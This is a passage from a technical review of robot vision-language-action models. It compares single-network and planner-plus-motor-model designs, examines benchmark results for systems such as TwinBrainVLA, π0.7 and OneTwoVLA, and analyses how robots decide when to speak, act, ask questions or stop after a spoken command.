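| Design | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|
| One trainable copy | 52.5 | 55.2 |
| One frozen and one trainable copy | 58.4 | 64.5 |
| Two trainable copies | 49.0 | 58.8 |
| One larger VLM (7 or 8 billion parameters) | 44.8 | 56.3 |

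The last two rows show that TwinBrainVLA's gain doesn't come only from having more weights. Two trainable copies have as many weights as TwinBrainVLA but did worse with both VLMs. A single VLM of around twice the size also did worse. The gain therefore appears to depend on freezing the second copy, which supports Yu and colleagues' view that the original VLM's representation of the scene is useful to the robot.

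The gain is less certain for the smaller VLM. Yu and colleagues ran 480 trials. If that total covers all four tasks, the difference between 58.4% and 52.5% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the true gain could be as low as zero. The 9.3-point gain with Qwen3-VL is more certain. Neither margin accounts for differences between training runs. A second copy also isn't the only way to get an improvement of this size, since LangForce improved slightly more on the same baseline with a different training objective.

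On a real arm, TwinBrainVLA put a red block into a box in 28 of 30 trials, compared with 22 for the version with one copy. When asked for a yellow block, a colour absent from the arm's own demonstrations, TwinBrainVLA succeeded 15 times and the one-copy version 9 times. When asked for all the blocks, they succeeded 3 and 0 times. TwinBrainVLA did better on all three tasks, but with 30 trials each, these results are weak evidence on their own. π0.5 did about as well as TwinBrainVLA, with 28, 13 and 2 successes.

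Yu and colleagues acknowledge that running two VLMs takes a lot of computation, but they don't report how long TwinBrainVLA takes to produce a movement. At two bytes per weight, two 4-billion-parameter copies need about 16 gigabytes of memory instead of the 8 that one copy needs. Linking the copies in fewer layers has little effect on performance, but the robot still has to run the frozen copy. With a link in every third layer, the Qwen3-VL version scored 66.7% and the Qwen2.5-VL version 57.4%, both close to the original results.

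Yu and colleagues also tried to transfer the benefit to a single VLM by training it to predict movements and to imitate the final vectors of TwinBrainVLA's trainable copy. With Qwen3-VL, this model reached 58.4%, about a third of the way from the baseline of 55.2% to TwinBrainVLA's 64.5%. Running one copy takes less computation, but it removes the copy that preserves the ability to converse. The single VLM has trained only on robot data and on imitating another network's vectors, so it has had no practice at answering people.

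The full TwinBrainVLA should still be able to converse, because its frozen copy is the original VLM. Given a picture and a question, that copy alone must answer exactly as it did before robot training, including any mistakes. This is a stronger guarantee than ChatVLA or knowledge insulation offers. But Yu and colleagues infer the ability to converse from the design and didn't test the finished system in conversation. The frozen copy receives only the camera images and the instruction, not the robot's state or anything from the trainable copy. It could tell the woman in the kitchen what is in the drawer, but it would have to guess if she asked what the arm was about to do.

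### A separate branch for predicting video

*iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, July 2026) describes a network with three branches. One handles images and language, one generates video of what may happen next, and one generates movements. Each branch has its own layers at the beginning and end of the network. In the middle, the branches' tokens attend to one another in shared attention layers. The language branch plans the task and tracks its progress, and the action branch turns each subgoal into a chunk of movements.

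The training order is almost the reverse of ChatVLA's. The researchers first train the language branch on questions, plans and spatial tasks such as pointing to an object. They then freeze it and train the video branch to predict future frames, partly from recordings of people handling objects. Next, they freeze both branches and train the action branch, starting from the video branch's weights rather than random ones. Finally, they train the whole network together.

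This reduces the problem that Driess and colleagues found with new action experts. By the time errors in movement can change the language branch, the action branch has already learned to control robots and should make fewer large errors. But the last stage unfreezes the language branch, and its language ability then depends on the text examples in the training mixture and how heavily the researchers weight them. TwinBrainVLA avoids this risk by keeping one copy of its VLM frozen throughout training, but it has to run a second VLM.

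Zhang and colleagues tested the model on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera angle, lighting, wording and other features of LIBERO tasks. It succeeded in 89.6% of trials, compared with 85.7% for π0.5. A version that combined video and action in one branch reached 85.9% and scored lower than the full model under all seven kinds of change. The researchers conclude that separate branches reduce interference between tasks, though the third branch may also have helped simply by adding weights. The comparison tested separating video from movement, not language from movement, so it gives no direct evidence about the conflict ChatVLA's designers wanted to avoid.

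The network produces about three new chunks a second on an RTX 4090, compared with around ten for π0, and the robot carries out 30 commands a second. To reach even that speed, the software stops refining the predicted video partway through and continues with the movement alone. When two successive refinement steps point in nearly the same direction, it also reuses the latest one for the next few steps instead of computing them.

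Zhang and colleagues experimented only with simulated robot tasks and did not measure how well the language branch answers questions after the final stage. They leave speech, clarifying questions and spoken progress reports to future work.

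## One network or a talking model that directs a motor model

ChatVLA, knowledge insulation and TwinBrainVLA all connect speech and movement layer by layer. A builder can instead use two models, a large one that converses and plans and a smaller, faster one that moves the body. Google researchers did this in April 2022, before VLAs existed, with a system called SayCan. It used a language model to break a request to clean up a spill into steps such as fetching a rag (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). Other software turned each step into movement. PaLM-E also relied on a second model. RT-2 then removed it, but Google, Figure and Nvidia all now build systems with separate parts for planning and movement.

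Kadam and Parsa split the two-model policy into a product of two probabilities, one for the planner's message and one for the movement that follows from it:

$$\pi_{\text{high}}(z_t\mid \ell_t,I_{0:t})\cdot\pi_{\text{low}}(A_t\mid z_t,q_t,I_t)$$

The planner $\pi_{\text{high}}$ receives the instruction $\ell_t$ and all the images so far, and produces a message $z_t$. The motor model $\pi_{\text{low}}$ receives the message, the current images and the robot's position. It doesn't receive the instruction, so anything the planner leaves out of the message can't affect the movement. For example, a user might ask the robot to put a knife away and warn it that the blade is loose. If the planner passes on only "put the knife in the drawer", the warning can't make the arm move more carefully.

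### What passes between the two models

| Message | What it gives the motor model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text subtask | What to do next | Says little about grip, speed or exact position |
| Path drawn on the camera image | Where the gripper should go | Leaves out depth and force |
| Goal image | How the scene should look in a few seconds | Leaves out force, and takes time to generate |
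| Code | Exact positions, loops and conditions | Responds only to events that the code checks for |
| Hidden vectors | Whatever training makes useful | People can't read them |

A subtask of five tokens from a vocabulary of 256,000 carries at most $5\log_2(256{,}000)\approx90$ bits. A hidden vector of 2,000 16-bit numbers has room for 32,000 bits, though a network won't use all of them. Hidden vectors also make it easy to train the two parts together, because a small change in a vector changes the movement slightly, so training can pass errors in movement back to the planner. But those errors could damage the planner's language ability unless the builders block them, as Driess and colleagues did.

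Readable messages also help in training. HAMSTER, a robot system whose planner outputs a path on the camera image, can learn from cheap data from other settings because people can easily label such paths. Kadam and Parsa call systems that pass readable messages "hierarchical" and those that pass hidden vectors "dual systems". They count π0 as a single network because its action expert attends to the VLM in every layer.

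### Gemini Robotics, Helix and GR00T

Google develops its planner and its motor model as separate products. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, released in April 2026, plans tasks and can call a VLA as a tool, just as it calls Google Search, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepMind launches Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 to meet precise physical AI demands* (2026). Its successor, Gemini Robotics ER 2, understands video better and can coordinate several robots. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, also stress that a robot has to time its decisions to events around it, which would be hard for a planner that works only from still images. The motor model, Gemini Robotics 2, can control bodies from tabletop arms to full humanoids, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes*.

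Figure's Helix 02 splits control of its humanoid into three layers. System 2 interprets language and sets goals, such as carrying the bowls to the counter, according to DonanımHaber's *Figure, devrimsel Helix 02’yi tanıttı*. System 1 turns these goals into target positions for every joint 200 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* lists System 1's inputs as cameras in the head and palms, touch sensors in the fingertips and readings of the robot's own position. System 0, a network with only 10 million parameters, corrects the robot's balance 1,000 times a second.

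In Figure's best-known demonstration of Helix 02, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions over four minutes. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that Figure published no error rates and didn't say how many attempts the video took. Figure has published results for a later version, Helix 2.5, which it tested in 30 unfamiliar homes. The robot had to pick up all the toys, fold and put away all the towels, or finish making the bed, with no credit for partial success. Леви reports in *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»* that it succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56%), compared with 8.3% for a version without pretraining on videos of people. If Figure's numbers are right, they are strong evidence that the pretraining helped, but they don't show whether splitting the model into layers did.

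In Nvidia's GR00T N1, a slow VLM passes hidden vectors to a fast action module. Nvidia trained the two together on data that included 780,000 simulated demonstrations, and a later version, N1.7, used 20,000 hours of first-person video recorded by people. Kadam and Parsa classify GR00T N1 as a dual system. Because its parts exchange vectors instead of words, a person can't check its plan by reading the messages between them. The plan is easier to check in Google's design, as long as the planner sends the motor model instructions in words.

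### π0.7 and its inputs

Physical Intelligence's π0.5 generates its own subtasks before it moves. In *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), the subtasks come from outside the motor model, either from a separate planner with the same architecture or from a person. The motor model has about 5 billion parameters, including an action expert with 860 million, and uses knowledge insulation. A third model, with 14 billion parameters, can generate goal images.

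| Input to the motor model | Example or range |
|---|---|
| Camera images | Up to four views, each with up to six frames taken a second apart |
| Robot state | Current and recent joint positions |
| Task | "Peel vegetables" |
| Subtask | "Pick up the peeler" |
| Goal images | Up to three views of the desired scene |
| Speed | Length of the whole attempt, such as 8,000 steps |
| Quality | 1 to 5 |
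| Mistake | True or false |
| Control mode | Joint positions or gripper position |

The motor model receives the overall task as well as the subtask, so it loses less of the instruction than Kadam and Parsa's formula suggests.

The speed, quality and mistake labels let Physical Intelligence train on failed and clumsy attempts without teaching the robot to repeat them. When the robot is working, the software always sets the labels to a quality of 5, no mistakes, and a speed near the fast end of the training data. To test the labels, Ai and colleagues trained eight laundry-folding models on four sets of demonstrations, ranging from the best 30% to all of them. Performance kept improving with more data when the models were trained with labels, but without labels it could get worse as the average quality of the data fell.

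Ai and colleagues also randomly left out parts of the input during training so that the model could work without them. They included goal images in only a quarter of the examples. When given a goal image, the model only has to predict which movement leads from the current scene to the desired one.

The goal images helped most when the instruction contradicted the training data. In that data, robots moved food from a fridge to a microwave but never back. When Ai and colleagues asked for the reverse, generated goal images were critical for success. They also helped with indirect instructions, such as asking for the object one would use to eat soup. Text subtasks seem to lose something the motor model needs, but the image generator is itself a large model trained on web data, so some of the gain may come from its broader knowledge rather than from pictures. A fairer test would have a model of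 the same size and training describe the goal in words.

The motor model takes between 38 and 127 milliseconds to compute a chunk, depending on how many of these inputs it uses. Generating a set of goal images takes 1.25 seconds on four H100 processors. The software requests new images whenever the subtask changes, or after four seconds. The robot keeps moving while they are generated, so for about a second after a new subtask arrives, it may be using the new subtask text with the old goal images.

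### Coaching a robot through an air fryer

Ai and colleagues asked π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which they had deliberately collected no demonstrations. On its own, the robot did part of the task after a few false starts but didn't finish, according to Physical Intelligence. It could do the task when a person coached it one command at a time, with commands such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". With coaching, it could also unload an air fryer and toast a bagel. Earlier models did very poorly under the same coaching because they couldn't follow the individual commands well enough.

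The coaching also produced training data for the planner. Ai and colleagues recorded which command the person gave in each situation, then trained the planner to choose the next command based on the robot's observations, the overall task and the previous commands. On five new tasks, the robot performed about as well with this planner as with a live coach. This didn't require anyone to steer the arm by remote control, which is usually the expensive part of teaching a robot.

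Physical Intelligence presents its robot's use of an air fryer as an example of combining known skills in a new way. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* questions this. The training data included DROID, an open collection of robot recordings, and one DROID video shows an arm opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a sweet potato. The company calls the recorded episodes "quite different" from what its own mobile robot did. Reports differ slightly on the relevant data. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* counts two episodes, one with the bottle and one in which a robot only pushes an air fryer closed, while The Decoder mentions two episodes of closing as well as the DROID data.

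The result is harder to interpret because a human coach supplied the order of the steps and the robot only had to carry out each one. The bottle video also contains the two most unusual steps, opening the drawer and putting something in it. Transferring that skill from a different arm, with a different object, to a mobile robot would still be useful generalisation, but it would be weaker evidence that the model can work out how to use an unfamiliar appliance.

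Ai and colleagues concede that they can't be sure which tasks are new to a model with this much training data, but they argue that generalisation consists of recombining familiar pieces. In a separate experiment, they removed the most varied fifth of the robot data, and the model became much worse at short new tasks. Removing a random fifth did less harm. This suggests that variety helps with new tasks in general, but it doesn't show how much the bottle video helped with the air fryer. The company could test that by removing every recording of an air fryer, including videos of people using one, then retraining the model and repeating the coaching.

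### General chat models that control robots

A developer could also use a general chat model instead of a specialised planner to direct a robot. In 2025, this worked badly even when the robot needed no fine control. Jacobs's *LLMs tried to run a robot in the real world* describes Butter-Bench, in which chat models directed a robot vacuum around an office with commands such as rotating or driving to a given point. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks, while people completed 95%.

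GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, gave a very different impression. Williams reports that Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected it to a cheap robot arm with paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The fifth attempt was strikingly good. Astra doesn't need a motor model for this kind of task, because it specifies the gripper's positions itself. However, this was a demonstration by an OpenAI employee, who chose the task and posted the result, and one picture doesn't show how often Astra would succeed.

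More systematic tests show both strengths and weaknesses. Astra briefly led RoboDojo, an academic benchmark of 42 simulated tasks, ahead of specialised models such as π0.5. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains that Astra did very well on tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise ones, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The specialised models had the opposite strengths and weaknesses, so a few more precision tasks could have changed the ranking.

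Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the company Artificial Analysis tested nine chat models on the same simulated humanoid in November 2026. The models moved the robot by writing code, and a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task, then was tested in new room layouts and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 71.0 out of 100 including partial credit, and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 57.5, and the original GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1.

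All nine models earned full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed a total of five dishes. In every successful attempt to move a box onto a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms without gripping it. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine broke a dish at least once, although they had been told it was fragile. The models could plan and navigate but couldn't reliably use the robot's hands, a skill that VLAs learn from demonstrations.

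Another experiment suggests that some of the difficulty comes from the connection between the model and the robot. The group Robocurve had Astra control physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes and an average computing cost of $164. Robocurve then let Astra adjust the speed of movements and send several commands at once. It succeeded in all 10 attempts, at an average cost of about $13 and with a median time of 4 minutes, which is still very slow for three bottles. If the controls made no difference, a gap in success rates this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

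### Comparing one network with two

A robot doesn't need two models just to move quickly. π0.7's motor model and the much larger ScaleVLA each contain a full VLM and still compute a chunk in a fraction of a second. A separate motor model is more useful when the planner has to reason at length. Astra, for example, pauses for seconds at a time before its next movement. A separate model is also useful when the planner runs in a data centre. Zeyu Shen, a Princeton researcher whom Williams interviewed, says the robot would probably still need a small model on board in case the connection failed.

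Using two models has a clear advantage for conversation. A chat model that never trains on robot data can't lose language ability from that training, whereas even the best single networks in the earlier experiments usually lost some. However, a separate chat model receives only the information about the movement that the software sends back. If somebody asks why the arm has stopped, the chat model has to infer the answer from the camera images unless the motor model reports the cause. A single network can have the movement and the question in the same context, although π0-style designs don't pass the movement back to the language part either.

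Passing work between models also creates more chances for error. In a six-step task where the planner chooses each step correctly 95% of the time and the motor model carries out each choice correctly 95% of the time, the robot finishes $(0.95\cdot0.95)^6\approx54\%$ of its attempts, assuming that errors are independent and nobody corrects them. If the planner detects every failed movement and triggers one retry, each movement succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the robot finishes about 72% of its attempts. This improvement depends on recognising failures, which VLM2VLA couldn't do reliably without help from Gemini.

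In the coaching experiment, replacing the human coach with a trained planner hardly changed π0.7's performance, so the planner probably added few errors beyond those the coach or the motor model already made. But the planner had learned from coaching on those same tasks, so it may choose worse subtasks in a kitchen where nobody has coached the robot.

Text, code and goal images are easier for a person or a program to check before the arm moves than hidden vectors are. A single network that writes its own subtasks also allows this check, so a builder doesn't need two models to get it. In both cases the text shows only what the robot is supposed to do next, and the movement may still go wrong.

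Replacing one part is much easier with two models. Artificial Analysis put nine chat models in charge of the same simulated robot, and their scores ranged from 29.1 to 71.0. A company with such a robot could have improved its performance a great deal by switching planners, without collecting new demonstrations. Robocurve kept the same model and improved what it was connected to. If the planner sends hidden vectors, the old motor model would not have learned to use a new planner's vectors, so at least one of them would need retraining. Even with text, a new planner might phrase subtasks in ways that the motor model follows poorly.

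A single network makes the most sense when important details are hard to put into a message, such as how a cloth is slipping or how firmly to hold a glass, and the robot has to react to both words and touch. Two models make the most sense when the robot needs to converse as well as a current chatbot and benefit whenever chatbots improve. Researchers could compare the designs by building both with the same VLM, robot data and computing power, then testing them on control and open conversation. The published comparisons all vary something besides the choice between one network and two.

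A general chat model that controls the robot directly would keep its conversational ability intact while using a single network. Williams quotes Chong Zhang, a researcher at ETH Zurich, who thinks it "totally possible" for one large model to be very good at both reasoning and movement. In results so far, such models still need help controlling the robot's hands. Faster responses and reliable grasping in controlled tests would be the best evidence for Zhang's view.

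## Deciding when to speak, when to move and when to stop

A robot that can talk and move needs a way to decide whether to do one, the other or neither. Ordinary VLAs lack one. Their training data pairs every input with a movement, and some builders delete the moments when the robot stood still. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six robot models an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks. Every model started moving in all 200 of its episodes, and five completed one of the tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes, depending on the model.

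Telling the robots in words to stay still didn't help. When Jang and colleagues put "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction, all six models still moved. A gate outside the policy worked better. The policy computes its first action chunk twice, once for the real instruction $\ell$ and once for an empty one, and the gate lets the robot start only if

$$D\big(A(\ell),A(\varnothing)\big)>\tau$$

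Here $D$ is the distance between the two chunks, and $\tau$ is a threshold based on how much the policy's output varies by chance. The gate held five of the six models still when the instruction contained no task. It runs only once, before the robot starts, so it can't help if someone changes their mind partway through the task. The researchers also fine-tuned a policy to hold still when the instruction was empty or meaningless. The policy never completed a task when given such instructions, but only one of three training runs produced a policy that reliably kept the arm in place.

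### Prompts, tokens and controllers

The simplest way to switch between speech and movement is a fixed system prompt, as in ChatVLA. This is predictable, but whoever picks the prompt has to know in advance whether a remark like "the knife is dirty" calls for a reply, a movement or both.

Special tokens let the model choose whether to speak or move. Developers add a few of these tokens to its vocabulary and train it to start each output with one of them. The software around the model then sends what follows to a loudspeaker or an action expert. The model predicts these tokens as it predicts words, so it can take the image and the conversation into account, but it can also pick the wrong one.

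A separate controller can make the final decision instead of the model. *VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) describes one for a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. A chat model turns what the user says into a structured request that names an object and a destination. A rule-based program then checks, among other things, that the request is complete, that the robot has learned the task and that the camera can see the object. It accepts the request, rejects it or asks for clarification. The system handled 55 of 60 spoken test commands correctly, including some that were ambiguous or addressed to somebody else. But the first author spoke all of them, so the result may not hold for other voices. The design also limits what the arm can do, because each movement policy handles only one combination of object and destination.

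### OneTwoVLA: one model that switches by itself

Lin, Nai and colleagues (2025), in *OneTwoVLA*, built on π0 to make a model that chooses between writing text and moving. It has one token that begins a stretch of reasoning in words and another that begins a movement. At each step, it picks a token $d_t$ according to the probability

$$\pi(d_t\mid I_t,I_{\text{ref}},\ell,R)$$

where $I_t$ stands for the current camera images, $I_{\text{ref}}$ for the images from the last time it wrote text, $\ell$ for the instruction plus anything the user has said since, and $R$ for its latest text. If it picks the reasoning token, it writes a new $R$, with a description of the scene, a plan, a summary of progress and the next step. This is also when it can ask the user a question. If it picks the movement token, the action expert produces a chunk based on $R$ and the robot carries it out. The model then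 picks again, and continues until $R$ reports that the task is finished.

To train the model, Lin and colleagues divided demonstrations into stretches for moving and stretches for reasoning, which included moments when the robot had finished a subtask, made an error or needed a person. During a reasoning stretch, the model is trained to output the reasoning token while $R$ is out of date and the movement token once $R$ is current. Without that rule, it might learn to keep rewriting its plan. The researchers used hand-made rules to choose the moments for reasoning, so the model learned to imitate their judgement rather than to discover when reasoning helps.

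OneTwoVLA succeeded in 87% of trials on three long kitchen tasks, 30 percentage points more than π0 and 24 points more than a two-model system in which Gemini 2.5 Pro planned at fixed intervals. In a separate test, people interrupted the robot or gave it ambiguous orders while it made hotpot or mixed cocktails. OneTwoVLA handled all 20 interactions and the two-model system handled 13. For example, when somebody asked for lemon vodka instead of orange, the two-model system picked up the right bottle but didn't go on to make the drink.

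If the two systems were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But the comparison doesn't show that switching alone caused the gap, because OneTwoVLA had trained on examples of these interactions and Gemini had not. On interactions absent from the robot training data, a version of OneTwoVLA with extra image-text training succeeded 72.5% of the time, while the version without it did poorly.

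With OneTwoVLA, the robot has to pause for two to three seconds whenever the model generates text, but this happens so rarely that a long cooking task took about as long as with π0. Constant reasoning also causes delays. In one task, Gemini's report that the robot had lost its grip on an oil bottle came only after the arm had reached the pouring position. OneTwoVLA's tokens don't make it quick to interrupt, though, because in its published procedure the robot finishes a whole chunk of actions before the next choice between reasoning and acting.

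### VITA-E: an active copy and a standby copy

*VITA-E* gets around this by running two copies of the same VLA. The active copy works on the current task while the standby copy listens. Each copy can produce five control tokens:

| Token's meaning | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Reply | Plays the text that follows as speech |
| Act | Speaks a confirmation and starts the action expert |
| Instruction | Separates the spoken confirmation from the command for the action expert |
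| Halt | Stops the current movement |
| End | Leaves action mode because the task is finished |

In the kitchen example, the woman tells the robot to put away the knife. The active copy produces the "act" token, a short spoken confirmation, and an instruction for the action expert. While the arm is moving, she asks what is in the drawer. The standby copy receives the question, detects that the other copy is busy with a movement, and answers without interrupting it.

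If the user says "stop", the standby copy produces the "halt" token. The software then breaks the active copy's movement loop and sends a final halt command to the robot. If the user asks for a different task, the standby copy halts the active one and takes over its role. Before the new task begins, the software runs the recorded movements backwards to return the arm to its starting position. When the robot is only talking, anything the user says interrupts its speech and goes to the standby copy.

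The researchers taught the model to stop by inserting commands such as "Stop!" at random points in recordings of robots at work. The underlying VLM never responded correctly to an emergency stop before this training, while the trained model did so every time in their test. Its accuracy in recognising that a task was complete was only 60%.

On a real humanoid, *VITA-E* reports the following results:

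| Interaction | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | 30 | 100% |
| Interrupting speech | 30 | 100% |
| Switching to another task | 30 | 93.3% |
| Speaking while moving | not scored | No visible pauses or loss of quality |

Thirty successes in a row are encouraging but compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%, far too high for an emergency stop. In the few failed switches, the model treated a new order as conversation and only gave a spoken reply. Spoken replies took an average of 2.26 seconds over ten tests, but the researchers give no stopping time.

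The second copy roughly doubles the memory needed for weights, and both copies have to compute when the robot talks and moves at once. *VITA-E* acknowledges that this takes more resources than a single model. The robot can't use the standby copy to move better or plan further ahead, since it has to stay available for when somebody speaks.

### Speaking and moving in the same second

A single model can also produce speech and movement together in short, regular blocks, so it doesn't have to choose between them. *End-to-end Listen, Look, Speak and Act* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model, called ELLSA. Every second, it takes in one second of sound and one camera image. It then produces eight tokens of text, or a token for silence, along with one second of movement. One set of weights handles speech and text, another handles images and movement, and the two exchange information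 through attention.

In simulated LIBERO tasks, ELLSA stopped correctly after 94.3% of spoken interruptions. It answered every general question without dropping its task, and it stayed silent when nobody spoke. Wang and colleagues also measured how well it did each job while doing both:

| Test | One job at a time | Both at once |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, long tasks | 84.4% | 73.2% |
| LIBERO, spatial tasks | 90.8% | 93.3% |
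| TriviaQA, spoken answers | 41.7% | 30.7% |
| Llama Questions, spoken answers | 70.0% | 62.7% |

Speaking hardly affected ELLSA's success on short tasks but lowered it on long ones, and moving made its spoken answers less accurate. This casts some doubt on *VITA-E*'s report of no loss of quality, which rests on observation alone. Speech and movement might interfere less when separate copies of a model handle them, but we can't tell without scores for both conditions. ELLSA could also answer questions about its own progress, such as where a bowl currently was, with 82.5% accuracy on a set of 12 questions.

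The extra computing time for speech can affect movement too. *VLALagBench* (2026) measures what happens when a robot acts on slightly old images. When the target moved at 0.1 m/s, a delay of 100 milliseconds, in which the target moves only one centimetre, cut success at setting an object down from 71.5% to 40.5%. A model that delays its next movement to finish a sentence could therefore fail at handing somebody a cup, even if it can clear stationary objects from a table.

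A single model isn't necessarily better at handling interruptions than a chain of separate models. *Embodied Interaction Policy* (2026) compares the two designs on robots that gesture as they talk, using 20 speech samples for each situation. The single model handled 90% of interruptions properly and the chain 85%, a difference of one sample. The single model was clearly better at matching its gestures to the speaker's emotion (95% compared with 55%).

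### How far the hand moves after "stop"

In the kitchen, the robot's hand carries a knife at 0.5 m/s when the woman tells it to stop. If the hand keeps its speed until the arm halts, it travels

$$d=v\,(t_{\text{recognise}}+t_{\text{halt}})$$

If recognising the word and halting the arm takes one second, a hand moving at 0.5 m/s travels 0.5 m in that time. A real arm slows down before it stops, so the distance would be slightly shorter. But that second begins only after she finishes the word. If saying it takes 0.3 seconds, the hand travels another 15 cm while she speaks.

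If the software lets the robot finish a one-second chunk after recognising the command, the robot could travel up to another 0.5 m. ELLSA's blocks also add a delay. If a "stop" ends just after a block begins, the model doesn't process it for almost a second. The average delay is half a second, or 25 cm of travel. Shorter blocks would reduce the delay, but they may make it harder to judge whether somebody has finished speaking. Wang and colleagues suspect that ELLSA's long blocks are one reason it made this judgement better than speech models with much shorter blocks.

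*VITA-E*'s 2.26 seconds, which would correspond to 1.13 m, is the time for a spoken reply. The "halt" token comes first in the output, so the arm can probably stop well before the robot speaks.

VoiceGuard bypasses the language model when the user says "stop". A small detector on a local computer listens for the word at all times and sends the command straight to the arm's controller, so it works even if the network connection fails. The arm halted in all 20 tests, with a median of 210 milliseconds between the end of the word and the last joint movement. At 0.5 m/s, the arm would travel 10.5 cm in that time. Half of the stops took longer, and a heavier or faster arm than this low-cost one would need more time to brake.

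The delay also determines how fast a robot can safely move near people. If the hand may travel at most 5 cm after "stop", a one-second delay limits it to 5 cm/s. With a delay of 210 milliseconds, it could move at about 24 cm/s.

A fast detector is more likely to stop the robot by mistake. The word "stop" might come from a television, or from somebody who has just said "don't stop". Some speech models without a robot body are designed to distinguish real interruptions from other speech. *DuplexSLA* (2026) describes one that works in blocks of 160 milliseconds. It keeps talking when a listener says "You are right", but falls silent when a listener really interrupts. *DuplexAct* (2026) tests whether such models ignore background speech and remarks addressed to somebody else.

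For a robot holding a knife, the two errors have very different costs. If $p$ is the probability that the user really wants it to stop, halting is the better choice when

$$p\,C_{\text{miss}}>(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$$

where $C_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of ignoring a real command and $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of a needless halt. If a missed stop is 100 times as bad as a needless one, the robot should halt whenever $p$ is above about 1%. That favours a simple detector for stopping and a slower, more discerning model for everything else, including the decision to start again. Neither is a substitute for a certified stop function.

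### When a question is worth asking

An instruction can be audible and still be unclear. In *Ask-to-Clarify*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a robot system whose planner, a VLM with 2 billion parameters, uses a token to mark each instruction as ambiguous or clear. If the instruction is ambiguous, the arm waits while the robot asks a question. Once the answer resolves the ambiguity, the planner writes out the full instruction and produces another token that either starts the movement or signals a refusal, for example because the object isn't there.

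The researchers trained the planner on 1,150 synthetic dialogues and then froze it while the movement part learned from 410 demonstrations. When they let movement training change the planner, the planner lost all its ability to clarify instructions. This agrees with the earlier evidence that robot training damages conversational ability.

The system succeeded in 82.7% of trials when given ambiguous orders, across 11 real tasks with 20 trials each. The tasks included putting one of several fruits on a plate and pouring water from one of three cups. π0 succeeded in 79.1% with clear instructions, a difference well within the margin of error. A system that combined a 72-billion-parameter planner with π0 reached 78.2%. The small planner therefore resolved the ambiguity about as well as a much larger one, at least for the kinds of task it had trained on.

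This experiment can't show whether the robot asks too often, because every instruction in the main test was ambiguous and asking was always right. Lin and colleagues found nearly the same success rate with clear instructions, but a robot could ask several pointless questions and still succeed. To measure how often it bothers users unnecessarily, they would have to count the questions it asks after clear instructions.

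Whether to ask depends on how sure the robot is and how bad a mistake would be. If its best guess is right with probability $p$, a wrong guess costs $C_w$, a question costs $C_q$, and the answer is misleading with probability $e$, asking is worthwhile when

$$C_q+e\,C_w<(1-p)\,C_w$$

In the kitchen, the robot may have to choose between three equally likely drawers for a knife. If a question takes 5 seconds and moving the knife out of the wrong drawer takes 30, guessing wastes an average of 20 seconds, so the robot should ask. At 90% confidence, guessing wastes an average of only 3 seconds, so it should guess. If a mistake would take an hour to clean up, the robot should ask even at 99% confidence, because guessing would waste an average of 36 seconds.

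Asking is less worthwhile when people sometimes give wrong answers. If one answer in five is wrong, asking takes 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 11 seconds on average, including time lost to mistakes. A robot that is 70% sure would do better to guess, which loses 9 seconds on average. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) points out that questions that are hard to answer produce wrong or uncertain answers, which lead to more questions. Its method therefore looks for a question that is both easy to answer and good at narrowing down the options. Asking whether the person wants the red one may work better than asking a more precise question about the angle of a handle.

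All of this requires the robot to estimate $p$ realistically. *CLARA* (2026) finds that large VLMs without specific guidance tend to overestimate how well they understand vague commands. Such a model would guess when it should ask. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a VLM scores how well each possible behaviour fits the instruction, and the question to the user lists the remaining options. This makes the uncertainty explicit, but an overconfident model can still give the wrong option a high score.

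Developers can also train a model to ask sparingly. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, with rewards generated by a language model, on a task that calls for as few questions as possible. A robot may not need to ask if it can look from another angle, which is the approach in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026). Moving the camera can reveal a mug hidden behind a kettle, but the robot can't learn that way which of two visible mugs somebody prefers.

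### Correcting a robot halfway through a task

People often realize what they should have told a robot only when it starts doing something else. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-model system that lets users correct the robot at that point. A planner sends short commands to π0, the model that controls the robot. The planner runs again every second, or as soon as the user says something. If its output includes words for the user, the software speaks them aloud and removes them before passing the command to π0.

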